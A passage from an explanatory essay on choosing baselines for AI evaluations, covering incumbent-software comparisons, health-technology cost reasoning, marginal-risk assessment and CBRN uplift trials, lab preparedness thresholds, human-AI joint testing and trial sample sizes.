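If the insurer's averages of 42 minutes with AI and 48 with the templates covered only the first version of each report, including rewrites and checking could erase AI's lead. Suppose reviewers reject one in ten AI-assisted reports and one in fifty template reports, and staff rewrite each rejected report in 48 minutes using the templates. The averages rise to 46.8 and 49 minutes, and AI's lead shrinks from six minutes to about two. If a supervisor also spends three minutes longer checking each AI-assisted report, AI becomes slightly slower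 than the templates.

The integration cost per report depends on how many reports a firm writes. A connection between the AI and the claims database might cost $8,000 and last four years. For an insurer that writes 1,000 reports a year, this adds $2 to each report, the price of three minutes of staff time. For one that writes 50,000, it adds four cents. Researchers should therefore publish the time saved and the costs separately, so that other firms can put in their own figures.

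The guidelines' template for stating a result covers the people and task, the AI they could use, the effect and its confidence interval, the comparison and the period. A larger trial of the same tools might report that, among 592 claims handlers at twelve insurers, access to version 3 of an AI assistant for eight weeks in spring 2026 cut the time to an accepted report by six minutes (confidence interval 3 to 9), compared with version 12 of the claims software after 40 hours of configuration. Because the result names both versions, a reader in 2028 can check whether either is still in use.

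### Usual care in medicine

Health services have dealt with this problem for decades. A regulator may approve a drug because it works better than a placebo, but a health service must also decide whether to pay for it when patients already have other treatments. Health technology assessment is the research that informs this decision. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence compares new treatments with those already established in the National Health Service.

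Assessors often calculate the extra cost of each extra unit of health:

(cost of the new treatment − cost of the old) ÷ (health gained with the new − health gained with the old)

Suppose an old drug costs $1,000 and gives patients one extra year of healthy life, while a new one costs $11,000 and gives them 1.1 years. Compared with no treatment, the new drug costs $10,000 per healthy year, which many health services would pay. But it costs $10,000 more than the old drug for an additional tenth of a year, or $100,000 per additional healthy year.

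When there are several options, assessors rank them and compare each with the next best one. For the insurer, the templates cost $1,000 and save 200 hours, or $5 per hour saved. The AI costs $5,000 more and saves another 100 hours, or $50 per extra hour saved. An hour of staff time is worth $40, so the insurer should stop at the templates unless the templates and the AI work well together.

"Usual care" can be a weak baseline because it may not be good care. A new treatment can look valuable because doctors use the old one badly, just as AI looked valuable beside software that nobody had configured. A health service that acts on this result may pay for the new treatment when using the old one better would have achieved most of the benefit.

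### Marginal risk

AI safety researchers apply the same reasoning to harm when they assess marginal risk, which is the risk an AI system adds to that already posed by people using existing tools. In a 2024 paper on openly released models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors proposed assessing marginal risk in six steps. Assessors describe the threat, establish how large the risk is without the models, and list existing defences. They then look for evidence that the models add to the risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

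Fraudulent emails show why the second and third steps matter. A model that can write a convincing one helps criminals little if they could already do so themselves and spam filters catch the model's emails and theirs equally well. It helps them much more if it can write a different, personal email to each of a million people, which no gang could afford before.

Trials can supply evidence for the fourth step. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a 2024 study, some teams had a language model and the web while others had only the web, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. An OpenAI trial with 100 people found mild uplift at most. A later trial found uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with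 Claude Sonnet 4. The studies differ too much in method to show a trend.

The web is becoming harder to use as a control. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that websites contain AI-written text. Participants may also use a chatbot outside study hours. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries in their biology trial, but researchers cannot remove every page that AI helped write.

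OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, uses a baseline with a fixed date. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. For AI research, the "High" threshold is help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The cybersecurity thresholds have no date of their own.

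Fixing the baseline's date keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed. If each new model made a novice 30% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, no single release would look alarming. After five releases, though, the novice would be 3.7 times as likely to succeed as before the first one.

But this baseline doesn't measure what one more release adds when similar models are already available. OpenAI has a separate rule for that case. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it judges that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, publicly admits the change and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions still allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level, because each reduction adds little to the danger the rival has already created.

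The 2021 baseline may not last. OpenAI repeated it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August, however, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed the Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

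### Testing people and AI together

If employees will use the AI, the trial should test the two together. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. They argue that such tests would encourage developers to build AI that helps people instead of replacing them, and would directly measure qualities such as helpfulness. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and would also measure what people learn, how hard they have to concentrate, and whether they rely on the AI when they should.

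Tests of people working with AI can rank models differently from tests of AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which making an AI system more accurate could make the team less effective, because people struggled to predict how a more complex model would behave. Results also depend on how people use the AI. In a study by Chen and Chan, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model did most of the writing. "With AI" can therefore describe two quite different trial arms, and a trial that lets participants choose how to use the AI would blend them.

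Joint testing supplies only half of the comparison. A claims handler who takes 42 minutes with AI saves 18 minutes if the alternative takes 60, but only 6 if it takes 48. Researchers therefore also need a control group that uses a well-configured version of the existing software.

### AI, a person or both

Once researchers know how often each method succeeds and what it costs, a firm can work out which to use for a given task. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work for the freelance marketplace Upwork, give a simple rule for choosing between AI alone, AI with a person's feedback, and a person alone. The firm picks the method with the highest expected value:

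expected value = chance of success × value of the task − cost

It compares two methods by dividing the difference in cost by the difference in the chance of success. If completing the task is worth more than this amount, the more reliable method is the better choice.

Yi and colleagues tested AI on 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that Upwork clients had already paid people to do. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and graded the results. When the AI failed, it could try again with the expert's comments. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of jobs without feedback and 51.2% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each rose from about 20% to about 33%. All three models are now well behind the best, but the method works for any model.

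Suppose an attempt by Claude Sonnet 4 costs $1, feedback adds $10, and a person working alone succeeds 95% of the time for $60. The third column below shows the best method for tasks of different values. The last column adds an option that UpBench leaves out, an existing program that succeeds 85% of the time for $15.

| Method | Chance of success and cost | Best for tasks worth | Best once the program is an option |
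|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 39.8%, $1 | $3–88 | $3–31 |
| AI with feedback | 51.2%, $11 | $88–112 | Never |
| Person alone | 95%, $60 | Over $112 | Over $450 |
| Existing program | 85%, $15 | – | $31–450 |

Working with AI looks sensible for mid-priced tasks until the program is included in the comparison, and then no task justifies paying for feedback on the AI's work. The costs are invented, and Yi and colleagues warn that their thresholds come from a simulation and will shift with the model, the task and the price of labour. In web and software development, feedback raised Claude's success rate from 68% to 84%, so $10 of feedback would pay off on tasks worth more than $63. In administrative work, feedback raised the rate only from 21% to 27%, so the same $10 would pay off only on tasks worth more than $167.

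The rule assigns a value of zero to a failure, but some failures do harm. If each failure cost the firm another $100, the expected value of AI alone would fall by $60 and that of the program by $15. The rule also leaves out the option of trying AI first and having a person do the tasks it fails, as in GDPval's cost formula. That can be cheaper than any single method if the firm can tell quickly and reliably which attempts failed.

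### Different firms and ageing tools

An objection to using an incumbent baseline is that firms have different incumbents. One insurer has good templates and another has none, so the same AI saves the first 12.5% and the second 30%. This difference still exists when researchers use a human baseline, but the results don't show it. Researchers could test the two or three most common methods and publish a separate figure for each. A firm could then use the figure for the method closest to its own.

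Incumbents also go out of date quickly. Many programmers now refuse to work without AI, so their incumbent is a model that may be only a few months old. Researchers can keep up by storing the tasks and grading criteria, and rerunning the inexpensive arms whenever a program or model changes. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose running inexpensive tests of every new model on its own, using simulated users to help developers try out designs, and involving real people only when a system nears release or a field needs a baseline. They caution that simulated users probably understate real people's tiredness, biases and variety.

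### Slow and expensive trials

Trials with people are slow. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), getting ethical approval, running the experiments and interpreting them could take weeks to months. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that AI changes faster than randomized trials can keep up with. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

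A stronger baseline makes the problem worse because it leaves a smaller difference to detect. A trial needs four times as many people to detect a difference half as large, so detecting the insurer's six-minute gain takes nine times as many people as detecting the 18-minute one. The table assumes that each person writes one report, that times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The last column uses the stricter standard of evidence that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI.

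| Gain to detect | People per group, usual standard (p < 0.05) | People per group, stricter standard (p < 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 20 | 33 |
| 6 minutes | 175 | 296 |

Researchers can reduce these numbers by having each person write several reports with each tool, in random order. METR's first trial similarly assigned tasks, rather than developers, to the two conditions. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between fast and slow workers, although someone who has just used AI may work differently without it.

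Even so, the small insurer should not run such a trial. Its options differ by about $1,000 a year, so paying hundreds of people to write reports would cost far more than a wrong choice. It would do better to configure its software, let a few employees try the AI for a month, and time them. The full trial makes sense for a supplier, an industry association or a government, because thousands of firms can use the result.

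### What a human baseline is still good for

People who track AI's progress have a better reason to keep a human baseline, because it can stay fixed while existing tools change. It also shows how close AI is to doing a job without help. A comparison with last year's software can't show that, since AI could easily beat the software and still be far from replacing the person who uses it.

But a human baseline is stable only because researchers measure it once and keep the result. If they tested a new group of professionals every year, the score would change as people got better software and came to rely on AI. Existing tools can provide a stable baseline in the same way if researchers record which tools it includes. OpenAI's 2021 cut-off provides such a baseline for biological risk.

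A benchmark can include both a human baseline and an incumbent baseline. GDPval already has experts' work, times and wages for each task. It could add output from the best existing program on tasks where one exists, such as preparing a price quote, and have the same graders judge it. The human score would still show how AI's abilities change, and a firm that already owns the program could see what AI would add.
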